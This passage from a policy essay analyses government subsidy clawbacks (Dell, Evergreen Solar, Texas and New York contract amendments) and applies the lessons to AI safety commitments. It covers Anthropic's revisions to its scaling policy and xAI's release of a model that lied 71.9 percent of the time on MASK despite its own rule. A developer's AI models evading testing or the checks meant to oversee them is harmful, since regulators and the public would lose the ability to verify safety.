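The local governments did well because their contracts were clear and Dell could pay. The company promised in writing to return $26.5 million to the city, the county and two local development bodies, according to Yes! Weekly's *Dell says it will repay economic incentives* (2009). It paid more than two months early in exchange for a $66,000 discount, according to the Associated Press's *Dell Refunds Money Early To North Carolina*. Dell kept the plant running until November 2010, according to Area Development's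 *Dell Stops Production at Winston-Salem, North Carolina, Plant* (2010), a month after the date when, by Craver's account, the amount it owed would have fallen by half.

North Carolina had paid Dell about $8.5 million and expected only $1.5 million back. It was also unlikely to recover at least $3.5 million in other support, much of it spent on training workers at a community college. Dell refused to return an estimated $6 million in job-creation tax credits, according to Mattera and colleagues. The credits depended on employment and output at the plant, so Dell could argue it had already earned them. The N.C. Department of Commerce's *Clawback Report* (2023) lists repayments since 2007, including one of $1,612. Dell's repayment of $1,512,000 is still the largest on the list.

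Evergreen Solar closed its Devens factory in early 2011 and laid off about 800 people. State officials valued the state's support at $31 million, while press reports put it at $58 million. Only $20 million of the $58 million came with a contractual duty to create jobs, according to Good Jobs First.

Massachusetts said it expected to get about $13 million back, but $7.5 million of this was a tax credit Evergreen had never claimed, according to WBUR's *Patrick Administration Defends Evergreen Aid, Seeks To Recoup $13M* (2011). The company would pay only $5.7 million: $3 million for the missing jobs and $2.7 million for moving out early from a site it rented for a dollar a year.

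The repayment due for the missing jobs was small because the agreement let Evergreen keep whatever it had earned. The company's chief executive told state senators that it had met 85 percent of its commitments in the first three years and did not intend to repay the grants, according to Banker & Tradesman. The remaining 15 percent of roughly $20 million in grants comes to $3 million, which is also the estimate in Evergreen Solar's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2011). The company added that it might not have to pay for several years.

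Evergreen Solar filed for bankruptcy in August 2011, owing about half a billion dollars. State officials insisted that they could still recover the state's money, according to WBUR's *Once-Promising Evergreen Solar Goes Bankrupt* (2011). The following March, Evergreen asked the bankruptcy court to approve the sale of the plant for $8.5 million, according to Law360's *Evergreen Solar Says Buyer To Spend $8.5M For Mass. Plant*. It expected to give the state's development agency $5 million in a settlement. The agency had leased Evergreen the land under the plant, which probably put it in a better position than creditors who held only a promise. Even so, the state would lose $9.6 million of its $31 million, according to a Boston Herald calculation quoted in FEE's *State Unlikely To Recoup Evergreen Aid* (2012). That is the loss after subtracting the unclaimed tax credit and $8.9 million in taxes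 from the years when the plant was running.

In 2010 Rhode Island guaranteed $75 million in loans to 38 Studios, a video game company run by the former baseball pitcher Curt Schilling, who promised 450 jobs. The state would have to pay only if the company didn't. According to The American Prospect, the company went bankrupt two years later and the state had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors. A clawback would only have given Rhode Island another claim on the same bankrupt company.

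Insolvency is a common problem for clawbacks because companies often break employment promises when they are losing money. Falling panel prices caused both Evergreen's layoffs and its bankruptcy, so the state's claim came due just as the company became unable to pay. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI oversight, cites the standard economic result that a company's assets limit what it will pay, however much a court awards. A government can partly protect itself by holding a bond or deposit from the start.

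### When a repayment deters

A company that weighs only money will keep its promise if

*C* < *d* × *e* × *R* + *L*.

*C* is the cost of complying, *d* the chance that the government detects a breach, *e* the chance that it then enforces the contract, and *R* the repayment, or the amount the company can pay if that is less. *L* is the reputational loss the company expects from a breach, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The expected penalty is *d* × *e* × *R*.

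Suppose the manufacturer, after its seven good years, could save $3 million by moving 200 jobs abroad. Payroll records give the state a 90 percent chance of noticing. Officials enforce only half of the breaches they find, often because they don't want to punish a local employer. The manufacturer expects to lose $500,000 in goodwill.

Under proportional repayment, the manufacturer would owe $2 million. Its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $900,000, and the lost goodwill brings the total to $1.4 million, so it moves the jobs. Under full repayment with interest, the expected penalty is $3.17 million and the total is $3.67 million, so it stays. But if officials enforced only 30 percent of breaches, this total would fall to $2.4 million, and the manufacturer would move the jobs even under the harshest rule.

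To deter this breach, the repayment *R* has to exceed (*C* − *L*) / (*d* × *e*), which here is $2.5 million divided by 0.45, or about $5.6 million. The state gave the manufacturer only $5 million, so a contract that caps repayment at the amount of the grant can't deter the breach at these odds.

The grant had to be large enough to attract the plant, while the savings from leaving depend on wages and markets seven years later, so the two amounts need not match. Even a company that is certain to repay the original $5 million gains, because borrowing that sum without interest for seven years is worth about $2 million at a 5 percent rate. Evergreen's agreement had this weakness because it charged no interest.

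Raising the chance of enforcement from 50% to 100% increases the expected penalty as much as doubling the repayment would, and the state can do it without changing the contract.

### A developer deciding whether to delay a release

Consider a frontier developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. It has finished a new model, and its agreement with a state requires another 30 days of outside testing before release. The other assumptions are invented:

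- The new model would increase revenue by 10 percent, and half of the increase would be profit.
- The developer never makes up the sales it misses during the delay, but loses no existing customers.
- It owns its data centers, and a Texas-style exemption has saved it $625 million in sales tax on servers. The state can demand all of that back.
- It expects a breach to cost it $50 million in lost reputation.

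A 30-day delay would then cost the developer about $277 million in profit, and a full quarter's delay would cost $850 million.

| Chance of detection and chance of enforcement | Expected cost of a breach | 30-day delay | Full-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent each | $206 million | Releases early | Releases early |
| 90 percent each | $556 million | Waits | Releases early |
| 100 percent each | $675 million | Waits | Releases early |

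With reliable enforcement, a very large tax exemption could therefore secure a month of testing, but not three months, even if the developer were certain to lose the whole exemption. If detection and enforcement each had a 50 percent chance, the state would need a repayment of about $908 million, nearly one and a half times the exemption, to secure even the 30 days.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the new model would raise revenue by 20 percent, the 30-day delay would cost $554 million, and the developer would be nearly indifferent at 90 percent. If customers simply waited a month and then bought the model, the delay would cost very little. If a competitor released a similar model first, the loss could last for years. Testing might also find a fault that would have cost the developer more later, which would reduce the net cost of waiting.

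The hypothetical testing clause described earlier charged at most $3 million per model, about what this developer would lose in eight hours of delay. The developer would therefore treat the charge as a fee for releasing early. The clause could still get it to run a cheap test that doesn't delay a release.

A much larger repayment might not deter a struggling developer. If the developer needs the new model's revenue to survive, it has a strong reason to skip the tests, and a bill it could never pay adds little to the risk it already faces.

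### Legal limits on larger sums

The state could try to deter the manufacturer by writing a $6 million repayment into the contract, but an American court might treat that as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The lawful sum depends on a reasonable estimate of the government's loss. It would match the sum needed for deterrence only by chance, because that sum depends on the company's savings and its odds of escaping repayment.

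Owens-Brockway gives governments some room to use repayment as an incentive. The judges assessed the clause by the conditions at signing, and held that an agreed sum is more appropriate when the loss is hard to calculate. That would help an agency that could never prove how much an untested model might have harmed the public. The judges enforced the refund even though, while deciding whether it was really a tax, they described its purpose as giving the company an incentive to complete the agreement. However, the clause only took back a benefit that the company had received, and a clause that demanded a multiple of that benefit would be much harder to defend. The opinion is also unpublished, so other Michigan courts don't have to follow it.

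Courts have less sympathy for companies that blame the economy. Midpage, a legal database, summarizes an Ohio case in which a company, Matrix, missed the deadline for a project supported by a state grant. Matrix said the recession had made the work impossible, but the court enforced the repayment clause. IndustryWeek's *When Business Gets Bad -- and Governments Claw Back* (2011) argued that clawbacks should allow for downturns. After Matrix, a company that wants such an allowance would be wise to negotiate it before signing.

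English courts accept larger sums. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Cavendish v Makdessi*, they have struck down an agreed sum only if it is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. That interest doesn't have to be financial. In a case decided alongside *Cavendish*, it was the running of a parking scheme. Bauer contrasts this with the Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law, which has no such test. A British agency could plausibly argue that public safety is a legitimate interest. Bauer studies a similar argument, that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping people able to take over from an AI system, but knows of no court that has accepted it.

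A drafter can often avoid the penalty rule by making the benefit conditional. The rule covers what a company owes for breaking a promise, so the contract can instead treat a missed target as a failure to earn the money. Under the Massachusetts agreement, Evergreen was not in default if it created too few jobs, but it had to return the money it had not earned. A state could similarly let a developer earn its tax exemption one year at a time by passing outside inspections. This makes a legal challenge less likely, but the developer still can't lose more than the benefit.

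A legislature can go further by setting a fine in a statute, as some AI laws now do. It can base the fine on the seriousness of the breach or the company's revenue without estimating the state's loss, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines. In the 30-day example, with a 50% chance of detection and enforcement, a fine of about $283 million on top of the lost exemption would persuade the developer to wait. The state could also fine a developer that had never accepted the exemption, but the fine would have to be about $908 million because there would be no exemption to take back.

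## Why penalties are waived and terms rewritten

In the example of the manufacturer that considered moving 200 jobs abroad, the state penalized half of the breaches it found. That rate was invented, and real rates are hard to find. In 2012, Mattera and colleagues surveyed state subsidy programs for Good Jobs First and asked agencies how often they applied their penalties. Many agencies said they had no such data or refused to share it. Later evidence from Texas and New York shows that officials can also avoid enforcement by lowering a company's target before anyone has to declare a breach.

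### What state programs required in 2012

The survey covered 238 major programs that together cost more than $11 billion a year. The researchers read the laws and regulations behind each program, asked the agency in charge to confirm their reading, and scored the program from 0 to 100.

| Safeguard | Programs with it, of 238 |
|---|---|
| Companies must report their results | 215 |
| The agency checks those reports independently | 148 |
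| Companies face a penalty for falling short | 178 |
| The penalty is mandatory and has no exceptions | 94 |
| The agency names companies that fell short | 38 |
| The agency publishes totals for its enforcement | 21 |
| The agency names the companies it penalized | 14 |

An audit, a site inspection or a comparison with unemployment insurance records counted as an independent check, but an official reading the company's own report did not. New York's Excelsior Jobs Program was one of the 67 programs that collected reports without independently checking them.

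In 53 of the programs with penalties, officials could decide whether to impose one. Another 31 had mandatory penalties with exceptions. Sixteen programs excused companies for an "act of God," fifteen for unforeseen business circumstances, ten for an economic downturn and nine for a good-faith effort. The last three excuses are so broad that most companies that missed a jobs target could claim at least one.

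Because agencies would not provide their enforcement records, the researchers instead judged enforcement by whether an agency posted enforcement data online. They suspected some officials of exaggerating their strictness, while others seemed to play it down for fear of hurting the state's "business climate," its reputation among companies as a place to invest.

The substitute is weak. In the same report, Greg LeRoy writes that officials who recover money usually avoid announcing it, so an agency that posts nothing online might still have been billing companies. Good Jobs First also campaigns for the safeguards it scored. The counts of written rules are more reliable, because anyone can check them against the statutes, but they describe the rules of early 2012. One of the 238 programs, in Kansas, had expired before the survey came out.

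The survey also cites newspaper investigations that suggest how often a penalty might be due. Gannett found that only 60 percent of Wisconsin companies that had completed tax credit contracts in the previous five years had hired as many people as they promised. In Minnesota, the *Star Tribune* found that a fifth of subsidized companies had missed their hiring commitments.

### When an agency gains by enforcing

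A state has good reason to want a strict clawback when it signs an agreement. Once the company has fallen short, the state may have more to lose by using it. The agency gains by enforcing only if

*R* + *F* > *q* × *V*.

*R* is the repayment, and *F* is the value of a reputation for firmness. *V* is the value of the jobs still at stake, and *q* is the chance that enforcing the contract will drive those jobs away.

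In the original example, the plant has 300 workers instead of 500, and the state can demand $2 million. Suppose each remaining job is worth $40,000 to the state, so that *V* is $12 million. The plant's manager warns that a bill could force it to close, and officials put the chance of that at 25 percent. Enforcing the contract would then recover $2 million at an expected loss of $3 million, so the state should do it only if a reputation for firmness is worth more than $1 million. If officials put the chance at 10 percent, the expected loss would be $1.2 million, and they would send the bill.

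The manufacturer knows much more than the state about *q* and has an incentive to exaggerate it. A larger contractual repayment would raise *R*, but it might also raise *q*, because it would be more likely to close the plant. Enforcement is easiest after the plant has closed, when *V* is zero and no jobs are at risk, but by then the clawback can no longer save any jobs.

North Carolina's repayments fit this pattern. The N.C. Department of Commerce lists 35 repayments under its two main company grant programs. Companies that had closed a facility or ended their project repaid about $5 million, and companies that had missed a jobs goal repaid about $1.4 million. Some of the gap is due to the contracts, because under one of the programs the state recovers money mainly from companies that leave early.

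Two of the other repayments came from companies that wanted more from the state. Novo Nordisk returned $129,750 in 2010 so that it could start another grant-eligible project, and ABB returned $705,000 in 2022 as a condition of a new grant. A company seeking further support is unlikely to leave over a repayment demand. This supports Weber's idea of barring companies that break an agreement from future incentives.

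The reputation *F* depends on other companies finding out what the agency did. If the agency bills a large employer publicly, the next company to fall short will expect a bill too. But if it can forgive the debt in private, few people will find out, so the agency keeps its reputation whether or not it enforces, and *F* gives it almost no reason to do so.

Elected officials also have a political reason to be lenient. Nathan Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Edmund Malesky have argued that politicians overuse incentives mainly because they can claim credit for the companies that arrive. If the state demands repayment, a governor who announced 500 jobs has to admit that the company created only 300.

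LeRoy thinks the fear that clawbacks harm the business climate is unfounded. He notes that they became more common in Texas during the recession, when the state was famous for creating jobs. This is weak evidence, because a state can add jobs overall and still lose a few investors who dislike its terms. He is more convincing about failures that make the news, where officials who do nothing may face more anger than those who ask for the money back.

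### Fifty-six amended contracts in Texas

The Texas Enterprise Fund pays cash to companies that are choosing between Texas and another state. Since 2003 it has been the country's largest fund of this kind, and by 2017 it had awarded just over $600 million. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House must all approve each grant. If a company falls short, the state can delay payment, cancel the contract or demand its money back with interest, and it lists these clawbacks on a public website. Mattera and colleagues gave the fund 85 points out of 100 for enforcement, one of the highest scores in the country.

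In November 2017, Jensen and Calvin Thrall, then a graduate student, requested the application and contract for every grant. They had set out to study economic development in general, and learned about secrecy largely from the response to their requests. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) described that response in an article on an early version of their work.

Texas gave the companies ten days to object, and they challenged the release of 45 of the 164 contracts. Many relied on *Boeing v. Paxton*, a Texas Supreme Court ruling that lets companies and governments withhold records if releasing them would help a competitor. Apple's lawyers objected to releasing almost everything in its application, including parts that were already public.

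The state also gave the researchers a list of the 56 contracts it had amended, about a third of the total. (The early version counted 46 of 165.) As far as Jensen and Thrall knew, neither the state nor the press had ever disclosed any of these amendments. Texas had also enforced some contracts, and 61 companies had paid clawbacks by then.

Jensen and Thrall obtained 48 of the amendments and sorted them into four kinds. Some contracts contained more than one.

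| Kind of amendment | Example | Clawbacks and secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical change | Cerealto, a food company, updated its name | Few of these companies fought disclosure |
| Lower jobs target | Lockheed Martin went from 800 jobs to 550 | Of 11 companies, 9 paid a clawback and 2 fought disclosure |
| Later deadline | Continental Automotive got two more years | Of 13 companies, 8 paid a clawback and 1 fought disclosure |
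| Broader definition of a job | Comerica could count staff at two subsidiaries | The most common kind; 7 companies fought disclosure, and 3 of those had paid a clawback |

Companies with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to fight disclosure than other companies. Those that had paid a clawback were 12 to 15 points less likely, but this result was not statistically significant after controlling for the size of the investment. Grant size and the number of jobs promised made little difference.

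Jensen and Thrall suggest that companies were hiding the fact that they had promised jobs in public and then reduced the promise in private. A company whose clawback was already on the state's website had less to hide. This explanation is plausible, but 164 contracts is a small sample, the researchers had no clear theory before they collected the data, and some of their results weakened when they added other controls. Apple's sweeping objection also suggests that some challenges came from cautious lawyers rather than from anything embarrassing in the file.

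### Concessions and corrections

Some of the Texas amendments look reasonable. When Lockheed Martin's target fell 31 percent, from 800 jobs to 550, its grant fell 27 percent, from $5.48 million to $4 million. The company came out slightly ahead, at about $7,270 a job instead of $6,850, but the state paid much less for a smaller project, as it would have under a recalibration clause.

Most of the companies that lowered their targets or delayed their deadlines also paid clawbacks. SpaceX failed to meet even its amended terms and had to repay. The researchers had no independent employment figures for the companies, so they could not tell how many amendments had prevented a clawback.

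This defense is less convincing when the state changes what counts as a job. Comerica, a bank, received $3.5 million in 2007 to move its headquarters to Dallas and create 200 jobs. Five years later, Texas let it count 15 executives, including the chief executive, toward the unchanged target of 200 if they moved to Dallas or Houston. The grant also had a wage requirement, and Jensen told Liz Farmer in Governing's *Corporate Tax Deals May Be Public* that "adding 15 executives is a great way to ensure you do it."

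Dow Chemical's amendments, which Jensen and Thrall count as technical, lowered the number of existing jobs the company had to keep in Texas. Dow was transferring more employees to another company than the number of jobs it had promised to create.

The timing of an amendment also matters. Texas reduced one company's jobs target a day before its deadline. Martifer-Hirschfield Energy signed an amendment on January 31, 2009, the day its first annual report on new jobs was due, although the amendment only postponed ten jobs until April. If a company asks for a smaller target a year ahead because its sales forecasts have changed, the state can treat the request as a new bargain. By the last day, both sides know that the company has missed the target, and an official who signs is in effect waiving the penalty.

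Some companies accepted smaller grants in their amendments, and Jensen and Thrall think they did so to avoid a public clawback. If so, these companies cared more about the embarrassment than the money. A government that offers an AI developer a fairly small benefit might therefore get more from publishing a breach than from the repayment.

New York was even more lenient. In 2016 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the Excelsior Jobs Program, which gives tax breaks to companies that create jobs. According to Governing, staff regularly lowered the number of jobs a contract required when a company was about to fall short. A more damning passage from the audit, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, describes staff adjusting the targets "after the fact to align with the companies' actual lower job creation totals."

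If officials set the target after counting the jobs, no company can miss it. The clawback would stay in the contract, and the program would report perfect compliance. Excelsior was a large program, due to provide $1.2 billion of the incentives for Amazon's planned New York offices before the company withdrew in 2019. Such changes usually come to light only in audits. Governing called it an anomaly when Foxconn publicly admitted that it would probably miss its Wisconsin jobs target.

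### How developers revise their own frameworks

AI developers also change their safety frameworks, and the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the best documented. They include parallels to most of the kinds of amendment that Jensen and Thrall found in Texas. The comparison is an inference, since no government was a party to Anthropic's policy.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the testing interval in its policy from three months to six. Its page of policy updates records that it had completed its latest round of tests under the previous version three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing. That is believable, but a manufacturer would give the same kind of reason for extending a hiring deadline.

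On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk in question came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights would add little to that risk. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic made the change just before it brought its ASL-3 safeguards into force that month.

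The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- It had found the capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and by the time it finished longer studies it had more powerful models.
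- American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had not followed.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible."

Anthropic added that it could have defined the next levels of safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It chose to change the policy "before we reach these higher levels."

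According to GovAI, Anthropic turned its own commitment to protect against theft by the most capable states, which applied at higher levels of capability, into a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a full case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It replaced these commitments with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and kept its existing protections.

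In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" inside Anthropic. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

The enforcement condition helps explain the pressure. A developer that enforces a pledge against itself collects no repayment, so *R* is zero. The cost of a pause is almost certain, so *q* is close to 1. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile only if the developer's reputation for keeping its word is worth more than what it would lose by waiting. For the invented developer with a 30-day testing delay, that loss was about $277 million.

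Outsiders disagreed about whether the rewrite was a betrayal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, argues that nothing stops a company from weakening a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

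Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the commitment and fall behind its rivals, keep it and later use an escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because a company that planned to use the escape clause would be tempted to understate the risk its model added. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause anyway. They still worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

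Williams and Freund are probably right that Anthropic's candor is better than a promise it did not intend to keep. Their argument also shows that the original promise was a weak constraint, because Anthropic removed it before it could become burdensome. The Texas equivalent would be a company that asks for a lower target well before the deadline, gives its reasons publicly, and approves the request itself.

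### Clauses about competitors

The escape clause that Williams and Freund mention became broader over time. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

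Anthropic's current policy instead starts with weaker commitments and promises more in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match them, delaying its own work until it does.

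These clauses resemble the excuse for "market conditions" in a subsidy agreement. In Ohio, official employment statistics could settle whether that excuse applied. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether its conditions apply, and will have to use its judgment. An outside agency would have the same trouble unless it could inspect every developer.

A developer can also leave its framework unchanged and interpret it in its own favor. According to Gallagher, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. The company said the rule did not cover a model built for coding.

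In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Under a contract with an agency, OpenAI would have had to ask the agency to accept its reading, and the agency might have agreed.

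### Changing a promise alone or by agreement

Anthropic is much more open about its revisions than Texas, which announced none of its 56 amendments. It publishes each new version of the policy by the date it takes effect, usually with a marked-up comparison, and keeps the old ones online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals the company has completed or significantly changed, including one for testing its own safeguards that it met in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also says in the policy that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it.

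Lockheed Martin needed Texas to agree before it could lower its jobs target, and it gave up $1.48 million of its grant in exchange. If Texas had refused, the company would still have owed 800 jobs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. This is a real internal check, but nobody outside Anthropic can refuse a change or ask for something in return.

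A safety agreement with a government would add that second party. But Comerica also needed an official's signature and got it, and the Texas and New York records suggest that a second party helps only if the official has a reason to refuse.

An agency might find it even harder to refuse a frontier developer than a state does to refuse a manufacturer. The value at stake, *V*, could include billions of dollars in data center construction and, in defense, a model the military relies on. The developer could plausibly threaten to build its next data center elsewhere. The agency's reputation would also matter more, because there are only a few frontier developers and each would watch how it treated the others. If it forgave one for missing a test, the rest would probably ask for the same treatment.

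### Making penalties harder to waive

Good Jobs First recommends mandatory penalties with no exceptions. If officials must impose the penalty, a company gains little by threatening them. But such a rule could push a struggling employer into bankruptcy, or force a developer to pay for missing a test that everyone agrees is obsolete.

A mandatory penalty is easy to get around because it applies to whatever target is in the contract on the deadline. An official who wants to spare the company can change the target the day before.

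A good contract would therefore also restrict amendments. It could forbid them in the last few months before a deadline and reduce the benefit in proportion to any cut in the company's obligations. Under the invented testing clause, which charges $1 million for each missed test, an amendment that dropped a test would also reduce the developer's grant by $1 million, so the developer would save nothing by having the test removed. The developer could replace an obsolete test without losing money if the outside tester confirmed that the new one was at least as demanding.

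Jensen and Thrall want governments to publish every amendment along with the original deal. Michigan already publishes its incentive contracts, and its economic development agency summarizes the amendments in its annual report. The local press covers them, often unfavorably. The state still lowers companies' targets, moves their deadlines and changes their definitions, so publicity evidently doesn't prevent amendments, though it does let people see what the state gave away. De Simone and colleagues found that reports to legislators work better than reports to the public, which suggests sending the amendments to the legislature too.

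North Carolina comes closest to doing this for clawbacks. A state law, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Clawbacks*, requires the Commerce Department to publish a catalog of every clawback in the programs it runs and update it every six months. Each April and October, the department must also report to several legislative committees on the clawbacks that companies have triggered in its main incentive programs. The reports must name each business and state what it did and how much it forfeited or has to repay. The April 2023 report includes amounts as small as the six cents that the state forgave a company called IWCO.

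The law has one large gap because it covers only clawbacks that a company has "triggered." If officials lower a target before the deadline, the company triggers nothing and the legislators never hear about the change. A similar law for AI safety conditions should require the agency to report every amendment, extension and waiver, with the date, the reason, and what the developer gave up in return.

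The same North Carolina reports show another way to make enforcement easier. In some programs the state gives its grant to a town or county, which must return it if the company it helped doesn't create enough jobs. The town of Pilot Mountain returned about $337,000 in 2016. State officials could ask for the money without confronting the employer, although the town may then have had to confront the employer or bear the loss.

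Jensen and Thrall go further and call for independent enforcers. The New York audit supports their case. Excelsior's staff worked for the agency that had promised the jobs, and they adjusted the targets to fit the results. The comptroller, who had made no such promise, exposed the practice. An independent enforcer still weighs the repayment and reputation terms in the enforcement condition, but has much less reason to weigh *V*.

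For a data center exemption with safety conditions, a state could have its economic development agency negotiate the agreement, a technical body decide whether the developer had met the conditions, and the comptroller bill the developer if it had not. Someone would still need the power to grant relief, because an enforcer who ignores *V* entirely may close a plant to recover a small sum. The state could give that power to the legislature, so a developer would have to ask for leniency in public, from people who had not negotiated its deal.

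## Whether clawbacks change what companies do

If the manufacturer employs 500 people at the end of the third year, as it promised, the clawback may not be the reason. The company might have hired them even without a grant because its products were selling well. Or the grant may have persuaded it to build the plant, while the threat of repayment had no effect.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure how often companies meet their targets, how much of the hiring the subsidy caused, and how much of that was due to the clawback. They have studied the first two fairly well, but the evidence on clawbacks is thin and mostly indirect.

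### How many companies meet their targets

Dong, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *When do firms deliver on the jobs they promise*, studied subsidies that states gave to publicly traded American companies between 2004 and 2015. The companies met the jobs target for 63 percent of the subsidies. In a 2022 summary for Duke University, the researchers called this a likely upper bound because they could study only subsidies with observable results, and they expect subsidies to work better where governments disclose more.

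JLARC, which audits state programs for the Virginia legislature, got a much lower figure. Only a quarter of the completed projects that had received state grants met their jobs goals, though most met their investment goals. *Front Page Failures* (2024), from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, put that state's record at one job created for every eleven promised in headlines. These rates aren't really comparable, because a headline can advertise more jobs than the contract requires, and a company can meet a target only because officials quietly lowered it, as they did in Texas and New York.

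Dong and colleagues found that profitable, growing companies met their targets more often and heavily indebted ones less often. Companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor laws at their sites in the state were also more likely to fall short. Many subsidies require decent wages, and the researchers argue that an employer used to offering poor jobs has to spend more to comply.

A company that had contributed to state campaigns was also 13.7 to 15.8 percentage points less likely to meet its target if it received its subsidy in a re-election year. Work by the economist Cailin Slattery suggests why a governor might accept a weak deal at such a time. She found that governors gained 2 to 3 percentage points of the vote in counties that won a subsidized project, however many jobs the company had promised. The gain appeared only when the news covered the deal, and it was largest for deals announced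 in the election year, before the company had created any jobs. *Political Connections and Government Subsidies* similarly found that subsidies were associated with later job growth in a state's industries only when the recipients had no political connections.

Companies that met their targets were more likely to get further subsidies, both in the same state and elsewhere. The link was stronger within the state and in later years, when officials were more likely to know how the first deal had turned out. Dong and colleagues conclude that governments take a company's record into account. That is plausible, but a growing company also has more new projects to seek subsidies for. Successful companies received somewhat better press coverage, but their ratings for social responsibility did not improve, even on the scores for community impact. If a company cares about its record, the chance of another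 subsidy is probably a bigger reason than the opinion of ethical investors.

### How much hiring the subsidy causes

A company that meets its target may only be doing what it had already planned. To test for this, Donegan, Lester and Lowe (2018), in *Striking a Balance*, compared how employment changed after the deal at subsidized workplaces and at similar ones that received no subsidy. From a Good Jobs First database of about 500,000 deals, they selected state and local deals from 1995 to 2010 that promised to create or keep at least 100 jobs, leaving out the very largest. For each subsidized workplace, they looked for five unsubsidized ones of roughly the same size in the same state and the same narrow industry.

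On average, employment grew 3.7 percent more slowly at the subsidized workplaces than at their matches. Those with up to 250 employees did better than their matches, while those with more than 1,000 did much worse.

Donegan and colleagues matched workplaces on industry and size but could not match them on their plans, so the results don't show that subsidies destroy jobs at big companies. A large company may ask for a subsidy while it is consolidating plants and cutting staff, and a small one may ask because it is about to expand. The researchers also suggest that large companies have the bargaining power to get subsidies without promising unusual growth. If so, frontier developers would be difficult partners for the same reason.

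Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of how often an incentive changes a company's decision about where to locate, expand or stay. He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive it, and that at least 75 percent would have made a similar decision without it. He also thought many of the studies overestimated the effect.

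In the running example, the state pays $10 million for 500 jobs, a nominal $20,000 each. If there was a 25 percent chance that the manufacturer created the jobs because of the grant, the state's expected gain is 125 jobs, at $80,000 each. If the chance was 2 percent, the expected gain is ten jobs, at $1 million each. In both cases, the manufacturer would have met its performance condition in full.

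A government that paid for safety tests would have the same problem if most of the developers it attracted already tested carefully. It would need to know what testing each developer did before it signed a contract, much as a jobs contract needs a baseline.

### What the threat of repayment adds

Nathan Jensen, who later studied the Texas amendments, examined the main incentive programs of two states in *The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation* (2017). He preregistered the study, recording his methods before he received the data. Researchers in this field can choose from many plausible comparison groups, and preregistration stops them from trying several and reporting the one they like.

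Jensen matched subsidized companies in Maryland and Virginia with similar unsubsidized companies and found that the subsidy programs had essentially no effect on job creation. Excluding the companies that had been subject to clawbacks for breaking their agreements did not improve the programs' overall performance.

The remaining companies did not grow faster than the companies they were matched with, as they should have if a few failures had been dragging down an otherwise successful program. This fits Bartik's estimate that most recipients would have acted the same way without the money.

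The test without those companies measures what happens when a state drops its failures, but a clawback is also supposed to prevent failures. Companies that kept their promises only because they feared having to repay would still be among those Jensen left in. The overall result is discouraging about prevention too. If fear of repayment had made many companies hire more than they otherwise would, subsidized companies as a group should have grown faster than the comparison group. The clawbacks might still have increased hiring if something else reduced it, for example if the states had picked companies with poor prospects. Jensen had no group of companies with the same subsidies and no clawback, so he could not separate the effect of the clawbacks from the effect of such other problems.

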